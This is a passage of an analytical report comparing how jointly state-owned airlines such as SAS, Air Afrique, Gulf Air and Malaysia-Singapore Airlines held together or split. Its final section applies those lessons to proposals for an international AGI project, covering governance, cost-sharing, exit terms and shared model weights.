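MSA had only two main owners, so neither had to worry that a third would reject the terms. Both preferred a split to the alternatives on offer, though Singapore pushed harder for it. The twenty months gave Malaysia time to hire Qantas, train crews and gain some experience. In 1972 MAS ran charter flights to London with a BOAC subsidiary and earned M$926,932 from the partnership before its own services began.

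Solvency probably mattered most. The owners of East African Airways were also few and willing to separate, but their airline was insolvent and broke up in disorder. When an airline can't pay its debts, creditors can take the aircraft before the owners have divided them, and the owners have to share out losses. MSA was profitable enough to leave its owners something to divide, so Malaysia could accept money instead of jets.

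Geography also made the split easier. MSA's Boeings flew mainly from Singapore, and many of its small aircraft flew within Malaysia. Each government also owned its route rights already, so negotiators could divide the business without breaking up many of its parts.

### Did division destroy value?

Between 1966/67 and 1970/71, MSA's passenger numbers grew by about 22% a year. At that rate, a single airline would have carried 2.8 million people in 1973/74. MAS alone carried 1.9 million that year, so Singapore Airlines needed to carry about 900,000 for the two to match that total. It probably did, although anyone who changed between the two airlines was counted twice. The split therefore doesn't seem to have held back traffic. But MSA was already growing fast, so growth after 1972 can't show that the split released value.

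The costs of dividing MSA fell mostly on Malaysia, which had to build or buy what Singapore kept. In return, Malaysia could choose its own routes and got the rural services it had wanted. Singapore got an airline it could run purely for profit, and its location on the route between London and Sydney brought in enough passengers without a domestic market. The split was probably better for both governments than more years of deadlock.

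The two successors also stayed on fairly good terms. According to the Centre for Aviation's *Malaysia Airlines & Singapore Airlines*, they kept a limited codeshare, in which each sells seats on some of the other's flights. This gives them some of the benefit of a joint network without shared ownership.

The African divisions look worse commercially. Fadugba reported that by 1985 Zambia, Zimbabwe and Malawi were discussing pooling money, equipment and staff again, because each was running a costly airline that duplicated the others' services. Ghana Airways bought a DC-10 in 1983, but had so few passengers and such heavy repayments that it leased the aircraft to a Caribbean airline for two days a week.

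## What separates the ventures that lasted from those that broke up

The five main cases differ in many of the ways that might explain why one joint airline lasts longer than another.

| | SAS | East African Airways | Air Afrique | Gulf Air | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint state ownership | 1951–2018 (three states), until 2024 (two) | 1946–77 | 1961–2002 | 1974–2007 | 1965–72 |
| State owners | 3 | 3 | 11 at the start and at the end | 4 | 2 large ones, plus Brunei |
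| Shares and votes | 3:2:2, with equal votes until 2001 | equal shares from 1970 | equal shares, votes by share | equal shares and directors | 42.79% each |
| Legal form | contract between national companies; one listed company from 2001 | public corporation | treaty company | treaty company | ordinary company under an agreement between governments |
| Main hub | Copenhagen | Nairobi | Abidjan | Bahrain | Singapore |
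| Private or foreign shareholders | private investors, with half of each parent company | BOAC, 1965–70, probably as a lender | French airlines and others | none | BOAC, Qantas, two shipping companies |
| Ban on competing | yes, for the companies | none known | none | none, only a weak promise of exclusive routes | none known |
| Exit rule | narrow grounds and no goodwill; free sale of shares from 2001 | none known | six months' notice | six months' notice, after four years | none known; ten-year agreement |
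| First owner to leave | Norway, 2018 | none before the collapse | Cameroon, 1971 | Qatar, 2002 | none before the split |
| Ending | share sales, then bankruptcy reorganisation; airline survives | liquidation | liquidation | three withdrawals; airline survives | division |

SAS ranks first by any measure of durability, but the order of the others depends on the measure. Air Afrique ranks second by how long the partnership lasted (41 years) and fourth by how long it kept all its owners (10 years). Gulf Air kept all four of its owners for 28 years. East African Airways lasted 31 years, but for much of that time Britain ruled all the owners and could settle their disputes. Kenya was the last of the three states to become independent, in December 1963, so the airline served three independent states for only about 13 years.

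### Number of owners and equal shares

Having fewer owners did not reliably make these airlines last longer, even though a small group should find it easier to agree. MSA, with two large owners, lasted seven years, while Air Afrique, with eleven, lasted 41. SAS and East African Airways had three owners each and had very different outcomes. The number of owners seems to matter more for how a partnership ends. Two owners can negotiate a division, but neither can continue the partnership alone. When one of twelve leaves, the rest lose little capital and can carry on.

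Equal shares don't clearly explain the breakups. Four of the five airlines had equal shares at the end, and SAS, which lasted longest, did not. But Gulf Air's equal owners stayed together for 28 years, while the West African Airways Corporation, in which Nigeria held 68%, lasted only 12 years. SAS's partners also had equal votes, so its unequal shares affected money more than power.

Equal shares probably do most harm when the owners have very different means. Chad had to put as much into Air Afrique as the Ivory Coast did. SAS's ratio was just as rigid but closer to what each country could pay. In 1950 Sweden had nearly half of the three countries' combined population and supplied three sevenths (43%) of the capital.

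### Who has the hub

All five airlines had one dominant hub, so having one can't explain why some lasted longer than others. Gulf Air did the most to spread its operations among its four owner states, but three of them still left.

The hub is a better guide to who leaves and who ends up with the business. Norway, Cameroon and Qatar were the first to leave their airlines, and none of them had the main hub. Neither did the Gold Coast, which broke up the West African airline. The owners with the hub usually did well out of the break-up:

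- Bahrain kept Gulf Air.
- Nigeria took over the West African airline's business.
- Singapore got all of MSA's jets.
- Kenya kept most of what East African Airways had in Nairobi. FlightGlobal later found a general feeling in the region, especially in Tanzania, that Kenya had benefited most from the collapse.
- Denmark is the only founding state that still owns part of SAS.

The country with the hub gains most from a joint airline and can most easily continue without partners, as in Kenya's case. The other countries gain less, so they have less reason to stay.

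Kenya is a partial exception. It ended East African Airways even though it had the hub, but Uganda had already founded its own airline by then. Norway may fit the pattern only by chance, since its government was also selling shares in other companies. Air Afrique had no successor, because by the end it had no aircraft left to pass on.

### Hostile governments and losses

Political hostility explains the break-up of East African Airways better than it explains any other. The three presidents had stopped meeting, so nobody could settle the disputes over money. States left Gulf Air without a comparable quarrel, and its owners remained allies. Central African Airways kept flying for two years after Southern Rhodesia's illegal declaration of independence, which Zambia strongly opposed. Hostility is therefore not necessary for a break-up, and it does not always cause a quick one. It does seem to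 make break-ups more disorderly, because hostile owners seize aircraft and cannot agree on their value.

Losses do not explain in general why these ventures broke up. MSA split up in its best years, Abu Dhabi left Gulf Air just after the airline had returned to profit, and Norway sold its SAS shares while SAS was making money. SAS also kept all its owners through heavy losses around 1960 and again in the early 1990s.

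But losses matter a great deal if the owners have not agreed in advance who will cover them. The Scandinavian governments had guaranteed their companies' losses, and in December 1975 they renewed and raised the guarantee, according to Utrikesdepartementet. At Air Afrique, each crisis required eleven governments to find new money. Both airlines that ended in liquidation were insolvent, while the owners of profitable MSA could divide it in an orderly way. So losses are a better sign of whether an airline will close than of whether its owners want to separate.

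SA Alliance Air, which South African Airways set up with Uganda and Tanzania, had both problems. Nseko (2026), in *Can Africa Consolidate Its Airlines?*, reports that the venture's long-distance flights needed about $420,000 a month in subsidies. The partners quarrelled over funding and control, and Tanzania suspected South African Airways of using the venture to dominate the region. South African Airways had spared its partners some of the cost, but the venture could not survive after South African Airways' parent company stopped paying.

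### Growing apart and being able to leave

Partners may also come to want different things. *Escape from Dar*, from Yesterday's Airlines, lists Kenya's capitalist economy and Tanzania's turn to socialism among the reasons the countries' aims became incompatible. In MSA, Malaysia wanted domestic flights, while Singapore wanted to expand abroad.

The Scandinavian countries grew apart too. Denmark and Norway joined NATO in 1949, before they signed the SAS agreement, and Sweden stayed neutral. Denmark joined the European Community in 1973, more than twenty years before Sweden. Norway, which never joined, also became a major oil producer. None of this broke up SAS, probably because all three still wanted much the same thing from the airline, a good long-distance network that none of them could fill alone. Disagreements about the airline itself seem to matter more than differences in general policy.

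The explanation that fits the most cases is how well each state could do without the shared airline. Cameroon and Gabon, which could hope to fill their own jets, left Air Afrique, while its landlocked members stayed. One of those members, Burkina Faso, lost regular air links when Air Afrique closed, and with them a way to export fruit and vegetables, according to a World Bank assessment cited by Nseko. Three Gulf states left Gulf Air once they had airlines of their own. In Scandinavia, leaving SAS became much easier in the 1990s, when European law opened the market to other airlines, and again in 2001, when the owners could sell their shares.

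It would be circular to conclude that an owner had a good alternative because it left. A better test is whether the alternative existed before the owner left, and it did for the three states that left Gulf Air. When each state announced its exit, Qatar's own airline had been flying for about eight years, Oman's for thirteen, and Abu Dhabi's for less than two. Having an alternative made leaving possible but did not determine when an owner left.

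Uganda fits this explanation least well. It had poor prospects as an airline owner, and Uganda Airlines collapsed in 2001, yet Uganda was the first East African owner to found a separate airline. Amin's government may have misjudged its chances or cared more about having its own airline than about the cost. Norway also fits poorly, because it stayed in SAS until 2018 even though it had the private airline Braathens for decades and could have licensed it for more routes. However, the contract made leaving expensive for as long as the consortium lasted.

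### Good rules or good neighbours

SAS is the only case with both a real ban on competing and a costly exit. The governments also signed a treaty with each other on 20 December 1951. A later amendment, the Swedish government's *Tilläggsprotokoll till avtalet den 20 december 1951*, keeps the treaty in force as long as the three national companies maintain the consortium, and allows a single state to give notice only after 1 October 2019. No other joint airline in the table had comparable commitments from both the companies and the states.

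The other cases make it doubtful that good contracts keep joint airlines together. Air Afrique lasted for decades without either a ban on competing or a costly exit. A fixed term also cannot hold a partnership together when both parties want to end it. MSA's owners had signed a ten-year agreement but decided to split after less than five years.

The East African case suggests that whether a joint liability clause works depends on which governments sign it. Kenya and Tanzania refused to pay Uganda's share of the World Bank loans, although each government had guaranteed the loans in full. The Scandinavian partners may have accepted joint liability only because they already trusted one another to pay.

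The Scandinavian partners had good reasons for that trust, since their companies had already shared liability for several years before the 1951 agreement. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, published the agreement's text for its member states in *Scandinavian Airlines System*. Other governments could have copied it, but that would not have given them the same relationship.

To separate the effect of rules from that of friendly relations, we would need examples of similar, friendly countries with weak rules and of hostile countries with strong ones. Gulf Air is the closest example of friendly countries with weak rules. Its owners were neighbouring monarchies with oil wealth and a common language, and their agreement let them leave easily and run competing airlines. They stayed together for 28 years, which suggests that friendly countries can do without strict rules for a long time. Then three of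 the four left within five years, when they wanted their own hubs and nothing in the agreement deterred them from leaving. There is no good example of hostile countries with strong rules, since such countries seldom agree on rules of that kind.

No government left SAS until after the reform of 2001. The three countries were as friendly as ever, which suggests that the rules, more than the friendship, had kept them together. But the market changed in the same years and gave them less reason to share an airline, so SAS's history can't show whether the new rules or the new market led to the departures.

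Most likely, good relations made the rules possible, and the rules then made the partnership more durable than good relations alone would have. In 1961, for example, the governments settled their quarrel over workshops by going back to the contract.

### State airlines with one owner

Many airlines with a single state owner also failed, so joint ownership can't fully explain the failures in the table. *Against all odds! Why the ‘three darlings’ failed?* (Amankwah-Amoah, 2014) compares Air Afrique with Nigeria Airways and Ghana Airways. Nigeria Airways and Ghana Airways were both founded in 1958, after Ghana left the joint West African airline, and each later belonged to a single state.

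| | State owners | Years | Main causes of failure, according to Amankwah-Amoah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Afrique | 11 | 1961–2002 | conflicting interests of the owners, poor service, too many employees, debt, global competition |
| Nigeria Airways | 1 | 1958–2003 | state interference, dependence on public money, resistance to large staff cuts, global competition |
| Ghana Airways | 1 | 1958–2004 | state interference, dependence on public money, fewer financial backers, global competition |

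Amankwah-Amoah calls the common cause a "liability of domestic support". Governments gave the airlines subsidies, tax relief and protection from competitors, which let inefficient practices continue. Managers became complacent, and patriotic customers put up with bad service. When African markets began to open in the late 1980s and 1990s, the airlines could not adapt quickly enough. Private Nigerian airlines, for instance, carried 715,000 domestic passengers in 1985 and about 1.76 million in 1995.

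The airlines with one owner had many of Air Afrique's worst problems too. In 1987 Nigeria Airways had about 500 employees per aircraft, roughly twice the international average. Air Afrique had 525 per aircraft in early 2001. More than $400 million disappeared from Nigeria Airways' accounts between 1983 and 1999, which is close to Air Afrique's total debt when it closed. The Nigerian government also kept fares artificially low. A first-class return ticket between Lagos and London cost $1,114 if bought in Lagos and $3,203 if bought in London.

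The conflict between the owners is specific to Air Afrique. But it lasted 41 years, compared with 45 for Nigeria Airways and 46 for Ghana Airways. If those two are a fair comparison, having eleven owners shortened its life by a few years at most. They may not be, because Nigeria had oil revenue and Air Afrique had French support. All three airlines also failed, so we can learn from them what the failures had in common, but not whether successful state airlines avoided it, such as Ethiopian Airlines, which belongs to one African state.

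Airlines outside Africa, and those with only one state owner, can also have partners that don't pay. The Belgian state was the only state owner of Sabena, its national airline. It held just over half of the shares, and Swissair held most of the rest. Swissair promised new capital but failed to provide it before its own collapse, and Sabena went bankrupt in November 2001.

Joint ownership therefore explains why partnerships broke up better than it explains why airlines performed badly. It was decisive in East Africa, where the owners withheld ticket money. It also explains why MSA was divided and why states left Gulf Air, but Gulf Air and MSA's successors kept flying. At Air Afrique, it added to problems that the airlines of Nigeria and Ghana also had without joint ownership. It probably played only a small part in the bankruptcy of SAS.

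Ethiopian Airlines avoids much of the conflict by holding minority stakes in separate airlines. According to Nseko, it owns 49% of Malawian Airlines, 45% of Zambia Airways and 49% of Air Congo, and it had 22.46% of the Togo-based airline ASKY in 2023/24. Each country keeps its own flag carrier, and Ethiopian supplies expertise and a wider network. The countries don't have to agree on a single hub or divide one fleet among many owners. But the partners depend heavily on Ethiopian, and these ventures are too young for us to know whether they would survive a serious quarrel.

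### The islands that did not pay

LIAT, an airline outside the main cases, can serve as a check on them. It was based in Antigua and connected the small islands of the eastern Caribbean. Eleven governments took it over in 1974, but by 2019 four of them held nearly all the shares. Barbados had just under half, Antigua and Barbuda had about a third, and St Vincent and the Grenadines and Dominica had most of the rest.

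LIAT also flew to islands whose governments contributed little or nothing. If a flight to St Lucia lost $100, the Barbadian government bore about $49 of the loss as a shareholder, and St Lucia's government bore none. St Lucia had no reason to contribute as long as others kept the flights going. The East African rule that a government must pay for loss-making services it demands would not have helped, because St Lucia could wait for others to demand them.

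In 2019 Barbados was trying to sell most of its stake in LIAT. The pandemic grounded the airline in 2020, and the owners could not agree to rescue it. Antigua's prime minister announced a liquidation, but his government then put LIAT into administration and kept a much smaller service flying. A new company, LIAT 2020, owned by Antigua and the Nigerian airline Air Peace, began flights in August 2024.

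LIAT fits two patterns from the main cases. First, the country with the hub carried on, while the largest shareholder, which did not have the hub, wanted to leave. Second, the airline survived about 46 years of losses and shared ownership, perhaps because the islands were small and had few other connections. Like Air Afrique, it lasted a long time because its owners lacked good alternatives, but this did not make it a healthy business.

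### Few cases and many explanations

Five airlines are too few to test eight explanations properly. They differ in so many ways that there is some support for almost any theory, and one more case could change how the explanations rank. Most of the evidence that strict contracts help comes from one airline, SAS.

East African Airways, Air Afrique, Gulf Air and MSA all grew out of European companies or colonial governments, and BOAC was involved in three of them. SAS is the only case without colonial origins. It also had the strictest contract, well-established states and relatively rich owners, so we cannot tell which of these advantages mattered most.

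The choice of cases adds another bias. People remember SAS because it lasted and Air Afrique because it collapsed, but ventures that never started leave few records. For example, Kenya Airways and South African Airways announced a joint Pan-African Airline Group in 2021, but Nseko reports that it was never formed. Amankwah-Amoah and Debrah write of the "mass disappearances" of airlines owned by several states, but there is no complete list of these airlines, so we can't calculate a failure rate.

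### Joint ventures between companies

Researchers have larger samples of other shared ventures. Prévot and Guallino (2012), in *La survie des joint ventures internationales*, list twenty studies of joint ventures, most of them between companies from different countries. The rates at which these ventures ended range from 12% to 85.5%. These are some of the samples:

| Sample | Share that ended | What counted as an end |
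|---|---|---|
| 186 electronics ventures of American companies | 85.5% | dissolution (43%) or acquisition (42%) |
| 204 electronics ventures of American companies | 67.5% | dissolution (27.5%) or acquisition (40%) |
| 234 ventures in Brazil | 51% | dissolution (11.9%), acquisition (32.4%) or sale to an outsider (6.7%) |
| 228 ventures of Dutch companies | 49% | venture no longer active |
| 720 Japanese ventures in Asia | 16.5% | venture did not survive |
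| 291 Japanese ventures in China | 12% | venture did not survive |

Part of this range comes from how studies define the end of a venture. In Brazil, about one venture in eight dissolved, but the rate rises to half under a broader definition that also counts buy-outs and sales. Gulf Air still flies, so it has survived under the narrow definition, but under the broad one it ended in 2007. All five airline partnerships ended under the broad definition, but some had decades in which to end, and most company ventures are much younger. The 86 oil and gas projects in Russia that Prévot and Guallino themselves studied were on average just over six years old.

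Closures and buy-outs also have different causes. In *The Termination of International Joint Ventures*, Mata and Portugal found that a venture's size and the specialisation of its assets affect the risk of closure but not the chance that one partner buys out the rest. Buy-outs depend on the venture's earlier history and on how the partners first divided the shares. Gulf Air fits the finding about history, since it began as a Bahraini airline and became one again. The difference between closures and buy-outs is another reason not to look for one cause behind both Gulf Air's withdrawals and Air Afrique's liquidation.

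The studies disagree about how the number of partners affects a venture's survival. One found that 40% of Japanese companies' ventures with more than two parents ended, against 29% of those with two. Two others found that more partners made ventures more likely to last, and one found no effect. Prévot and Guallino try to reconcile these results by arguing that extra partners make a venture harder to manage at first but become an advantage as everyone learns to cooperate. Their estimates imply that extra partners begin to improve a venture's chances after about 35 months.

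That would fit the case of Air Afrique, but the figures are hard to trust. Taken literally, the simpler model implies that each additional partner multiplies a venture's risk of ending by more than 170. The study also measures a venture's age when it ended or when the study stopped, so the age used to explain survival partly reflects how long the venture survived.

The evidence for a ban on competing is stronger. Park and Russo's *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (1996) studied the 204 electronics ventures in the table and found that ventures were significantly less likely to survive when the partners competed outside them. SAS's non-compete clause addressed this kind of competition, which Gulf Air's agreement allowed. But other studies in Prévot and Guallino's review found no significant effect. Park and Russo also measured competition rather than contracts, so their result doesn't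 prove that a non-compete clause would have kept Qatar in Gulf Air.

The evidence on equal shares is mixed, but most studies find either no effect or a negative one. Earlier cooperation between the partners usually helps, and may have helped SAS. In the simpler of Prévot and Guallino's models, ventures set up to transfer technology ended more often. Prévot and Guallino point out that such an ending can be a success, because the partner has learned what it wanted to know.

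### Organisations founded by governments

Intergovernmental organisations are closer to joint airlines in that their members are states. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) counted 561 founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. It included only bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.

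An organisation counted as dead if its members dissolved it, it merged into another, a substantially different successor replaced it, or it had shown no activity for ten years. Forty-eight organisations died through inactivity. Another 61 had successors that took over some of their work, so a death in these data doesn't always mean that cooperation stopped.

Most joint airlines would not meet Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's definition. SAS's members were companies, and MSA had only two independent states among its owners. UIA's yearbook entry on international organisations, *East African Airways Corporation (EAA)*, lists the airline as part of the East African Community from 1967, and she excludes bodies subordinate to other organisations. Air Afrique and Gulf Air, which governments created by treaty, come closest.

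Her figures are still useful for comparison. The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within twenty years. SAS, Air Afrique and Gulf Air all lasted longer than that average as partnerships, and so did East African Airways if its colonial years count. By this measure, joint airlines were not unusually fragile, although the well-known ones probably lasted longer than most.

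Organisations with more members had a lower risk of death. By her main estimate, the risk was about 23% lower for an organisation with eleven members than for an otherwise similar one with three. However, she counted members at the end of each organisation's life, so some may have had many members because they were successful. The estimate is also weak evidence about joint ownership, since a new member of an ordinary organisation doesn't have to share a fleet or a hub.

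In a later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that outside shocks are a leading reason these organizations end. The airlines also faced such shocks, including Amin's coup and the halving of the CFA franc's value. But Gulf Air's owners withdrew during several years of rapid economic growth, which is harder to call a shock.

Departures can also themselves endanger a venture. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. Air Afrique continued after losing Cameroon and Gabon, two of its twelve members, while Gulf Air's partnership ended after three of its four owners had left. The same study found that organisations tend to survive the departure of the strongest state in their region, and that many such states return, often after reforms. Abu Dhabi,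 Gulf Air's richest owner, did not return, because it had left to build its own hub.

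## What the airline cases can and cannot show about a joint AI project

Since 2023, researchers have published several plans for an AI developer that a group of states would own or control together. Some aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do practically all economically useful work at least as well as people. The researchers use Intelsat (an organisation of states that ran communications satellites), CERN (the European physics laboratory) and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. They don't draw on the history of joint airlines. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it mentions SAS only as a flag carrier like Iberia or Japan Airlines. This report adds the comparison with airlines, and the researchers might not accept it.

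### Plans for a shared developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest plan. A treaty would allow only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI. The signatories would require cloud companies to refuse any other training run that used more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The institution's scientists would sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar work after they left.

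The research organisation Forethought prefers Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, which gave the US 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5% under the original terms. Important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the US share, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. In return for these favourable terms, the US promised to renegotiate them later, and the agreement of 1973 capped its share at 40%. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969. Its members privatised it in 2001, after other satellite systems and undersea cables had begun to compete with it. Joint ownership of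 SAS lost its purpose in a similar way.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) draws on this history to propose a plan, with a draft treaty. Nine countries would found "Intelsat for AGI" and hire one or more companies to do the work. The project would encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. The US would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Companies would have no votes. If companies bought all 23% and votes were proportional to the other shares, the US would have 52 votes out of 77, just over the two thirds that major decisions require. Forethought also wants two thirds of the founding members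 to agree to such decisions, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed pooling Europe's AI resources on the model of CERN (The Next Web, 2024). An opinion piece in Science|Business later argued that the Commission's initiatives fell far short of this. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a detailed plan. EU countries would join with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Representatives of the member countries would decide on strategy but stay out of daily management, because governments might otherwise favour projects that benefit their own industries.

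In the plan by Tan and colleagues, each country would take part in a "Public AI Company" through a national firm or laboratory, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. Managers would decide on commercial grounds, as at SAS, and no country would have a permanent quota of the work.

| Plan | Site | Shares and votes | Money | Access to models | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | one guarded site in a neutral country, such as Singapore | none given | no budget | members share the benefits | no rule |
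| Intelsat for AGI | half the compute in the US, half in other founding states | US 52%; two thirds for major decisions | owners buy shares, partly in stages | owners vote on each release | no rule in the draft treaty |
| CERN for AI | central site, with compute hubs in several countries | board of member governments; supermajority for strategy, its size left open | €30–35 billion over three years | open at first, restricted as models become more dangerous | expulsion for serious breaches |
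| Airbus for AI | laboratories and data centres in member countries | structure left open | about $150,000 of computing for a first product | each country adapts shared models | planned shutdown if the company fails |

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership without the US or China. It calls the members "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have money and researchers but cannot reach the frontier alone. By its count, in October 2025 the US had computing capacity equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) adds that such governments should bind themselves to buy from one another's suppliers, which would give those suppliers reliable customers. Governments left Air Afrique tickets unpaid, which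 suggests that an agreement to buy should also set payment deadlines.

### From hubs to data centres

Most of the disputes between airline owners have a counterpart in AI. Airline owners disputed where to put the hub, and the members of an AI project could dispute where to put the data centres that train and run its models. Passengers have to travel to a hub, but people can use a model that runs in another country, so a government without a data centre would lose less than Tanzania did when flights went to Nairobi.

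It would be at greater risk, though, because the host could take over the data centre, as Kenya kept the joint airline's workshops. Forethought worries that the US might do this once the project had built AGI, and proposes kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could use. If each leader could use them alone, any of nine governments could halt the project over an unrelated quarrel. Uganda and Tanzania had to withhold ticket money for years to halt East African Airways.

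In a joint AI project, research posts would take the place of airline jobs. There would be fewer of them, but they would provide more than employment, since a country whose citizens work on the models learns how to build them. The Centre for Future Generations proposes spreading the less sensitive research among several countries and keeping the sensitive work at a central facility. The most important posts would still be in one place, as they were in Abidjan despite Air Afrique's nominal head offices elsewhere. The Centre rejects nationality requirements in hiring, such as those that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, imposed on itself. SAS's owners also decided in 1961 to put business before national balance, but only after trying to combine the two for a decade.

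The AI equivalents of route rights are chips, electricity and access to the finished models. Each of an airline's owners brought rights that only it could grant, and could take them back when it left. With AI, a few governments control most of what everyone needs. Forethought describes ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as irreplaceable for now. The Dutch government would therefore have more bargaining power than its investment alone would give it.

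A state that left a joint AI project could keep the buildings and power stations on its territory, but it might lose its supply of chips. Forethought's draft treaty makes the right to buy frontier chips a benefit of membership. Cameroon, by contrast, kept its right to fly to Paris when it left Air Afrique.

Countries' desire for prestige might be easier to satisfy in a joint AI project than in a joint airline. Malaysia and Singapore could not both put their names on the same airline without quarrelling over it, but several countries can adapt the same base model and sell it under their own brands. Tan and colleagues have this in mind when they compare national AI companies to flag carriers.

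Some governments, however, already have a developer to promote. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before its autumn 2026 federal budget, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. If Canada part-owned a joint project, it would be in much the same position as Qatar when Qatar owned shares in both Gulf Air and Qatar Airways. Canada could gain by sending contracts and researchers to Cohere.

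Tan and colleagues would bring national companies into the joint one. Forethought would forbid members to train models with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. That limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, probably in part because models grew between 2023 and 2026. Owners who relied on such a non-compete clause would have to keep renegotiating it as models grew, whereas the SAS partners could define their business once, as air traffic.

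### A bill that doubles every year

Money would probably cause the worst disputes. In an invented example, a project costs 7 billion in its first year, the cost doubles every year, and three states share it in SAS's ratio of 3:2:2.

| Year | Whole project | Largest owner | Each smaller owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 billion | 3 billion | 2 billion |
| 2 | 14 billion | 6 billion | 4 billion |
| 3 | 28 billion | 12 billion | 8 billion |
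| 4 | 56 billion | 24 billion | 16 billion |
| Total | 105 billion | 45 billion | 30 billion |

Every year after the first, each owner has to pay more than it has paid in all the previous years combined, so the money already spent is a weak reason to stay.

Halfway through the second year, two of the owners vote to spend 28 billion in the third year, and one of the smaller owners refuses. Under SAS's exit clause, that smaller owner could leave six months later with two sevenths of the net assets, excluding goodwill. By then it would have paid 6 billion.

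The amount a departing owner could claim depends mainly on what the chips are still worth. The Centre for Future Generations expects about €25 billion of its €30–35 billion budget to go to data centres, and puts the average life of AI chips at four years. This example therefore assumes that 5 of every 7 billion buys equipment at the start of each year, that the equipment loses a quarter of its original price annually, and that the project has no debts. When the owner leaves, the first year's equipment is worth 2.5 billion and the second year's 7.5 billion. The owner's two-sevenths share of that 10 billion is about 2.9 billion, less than half of what it put in. If resale prices halved every year instead, it would receive about 1.8 billion.

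The valuation date also disadvantages a partner that leaves. The agreement between the SAS partners values the assets on the day a voluntary withdrawal takes effect, not on the day of the notice. In the example, the equipment loses enough value in the six months between those dates to cut the payment by about half a billion.

The trained model is much harder to value. The departing owner would get nothing for it if arbitrators counted it as goodwill, but could claim another 4 billion if they thought a buyer would pay 14 billion for the weights alone. SAS's arbitrators may also decide whether a partner receives its share in cash or in kind, and must give special weight to the justified interests of the other partners. The departing owner might well prefer a copy of the model. Making one would cost the remaining owners almost nothing, but they would have good reason to refuse, because it would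 give a former partner the means to compete with them.

Their own costs would rise as well, because they would now own three fifths and two fifths of the project. Before they paid the leaver anything, one owner's bill for the third year would rise from 12 to 16.8 billion and the other's from 8 to 11.2 billion. The remaining smaller owner had voted for the expansion and could not use the exit clause until the next one, when it might want to leave too.

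The assumption that costs double every year falls between two projections by Abecassis and colleagues. They project that the leading cluster of AI chips will cost $3 billion in 2025 and $20.6 billion in 2028, an increase of about 90% a year. At that rate, a smaller owner would pay 26.7 billion over the four years instead of 30 billion. They expect the cost of the leading training run to grow faster, from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, which would raise the owner's total to 44 billion. Company spending has been growing somewhat more slowly. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77% more than in 2025, though not all of it was for AI.

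Forecasts for later years differ widely. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the training costs that Abecassis and colleagues project kept rising at the same rate, they would reach about $37 billion in 2030.

Governments would find it hard to sign a long commitment when costs grow like this. The Centre for Future Generations suggests following CERN, whose members promise to pay for at least seven years. In the example, a seven-year promise would cost each smaller owner 254 billion. Governments could agree to a spending limit instead, but the project might then fall behind.

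A joint project might not have to match the leaders' spending. Abecassis and colleagues point out that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. Tan and colleagues propose building demand for existing open models first. Owners could meet a cheaper project's capital calls more easily, but they would also find it easier to do without the project unless it offered something they couldn't get elsewhere.

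### Copies, lenders and armies

When Malaysia and Singapore divided their airline, each jet could go to only one of them, whereas two owners of an AI model can each keep a complete copy. That makes a division easier to negotiate, but each departure could create another state with its own frontier model. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading in a multilateral project, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable.

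Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights so that nobody can unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agree. With nine founders, six would have to agree. If three left with their parts, all six remaining founders would have to agree, and if a fourth left, nobody could unlock the weights. The project would therefore need a way to reissue the parts after each departure. It would also have to decrypt the model to run it, so a host government might still get a copy. Forethought recommends the scheme only "if technically feasible".

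Researchers also take knowledge home, even if they take no files. But neither their knowledge nor a copied model stays current for long. A departing state would still need chips, electricity and a research team to keep up, just as Cameroon needed aircraft as well as its route to Paris.

The owners could avoid fighting over copies of the models by publishing everything. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) proposed an international laboratory that would make its base models freely available. Other states could then use the models as freely as the owners without paying, so some might leave the funding to others, as St Lucia did with LIAT.

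Chips also make poor security for loans. Air Afrique could buy Airbuses on credit partly because lenders could repossess the planes, which can fly for decades. A lender that repossessed four-year-old chips might recover very little, so a joint AI project would probably depend more on its owners' money than an airline does.

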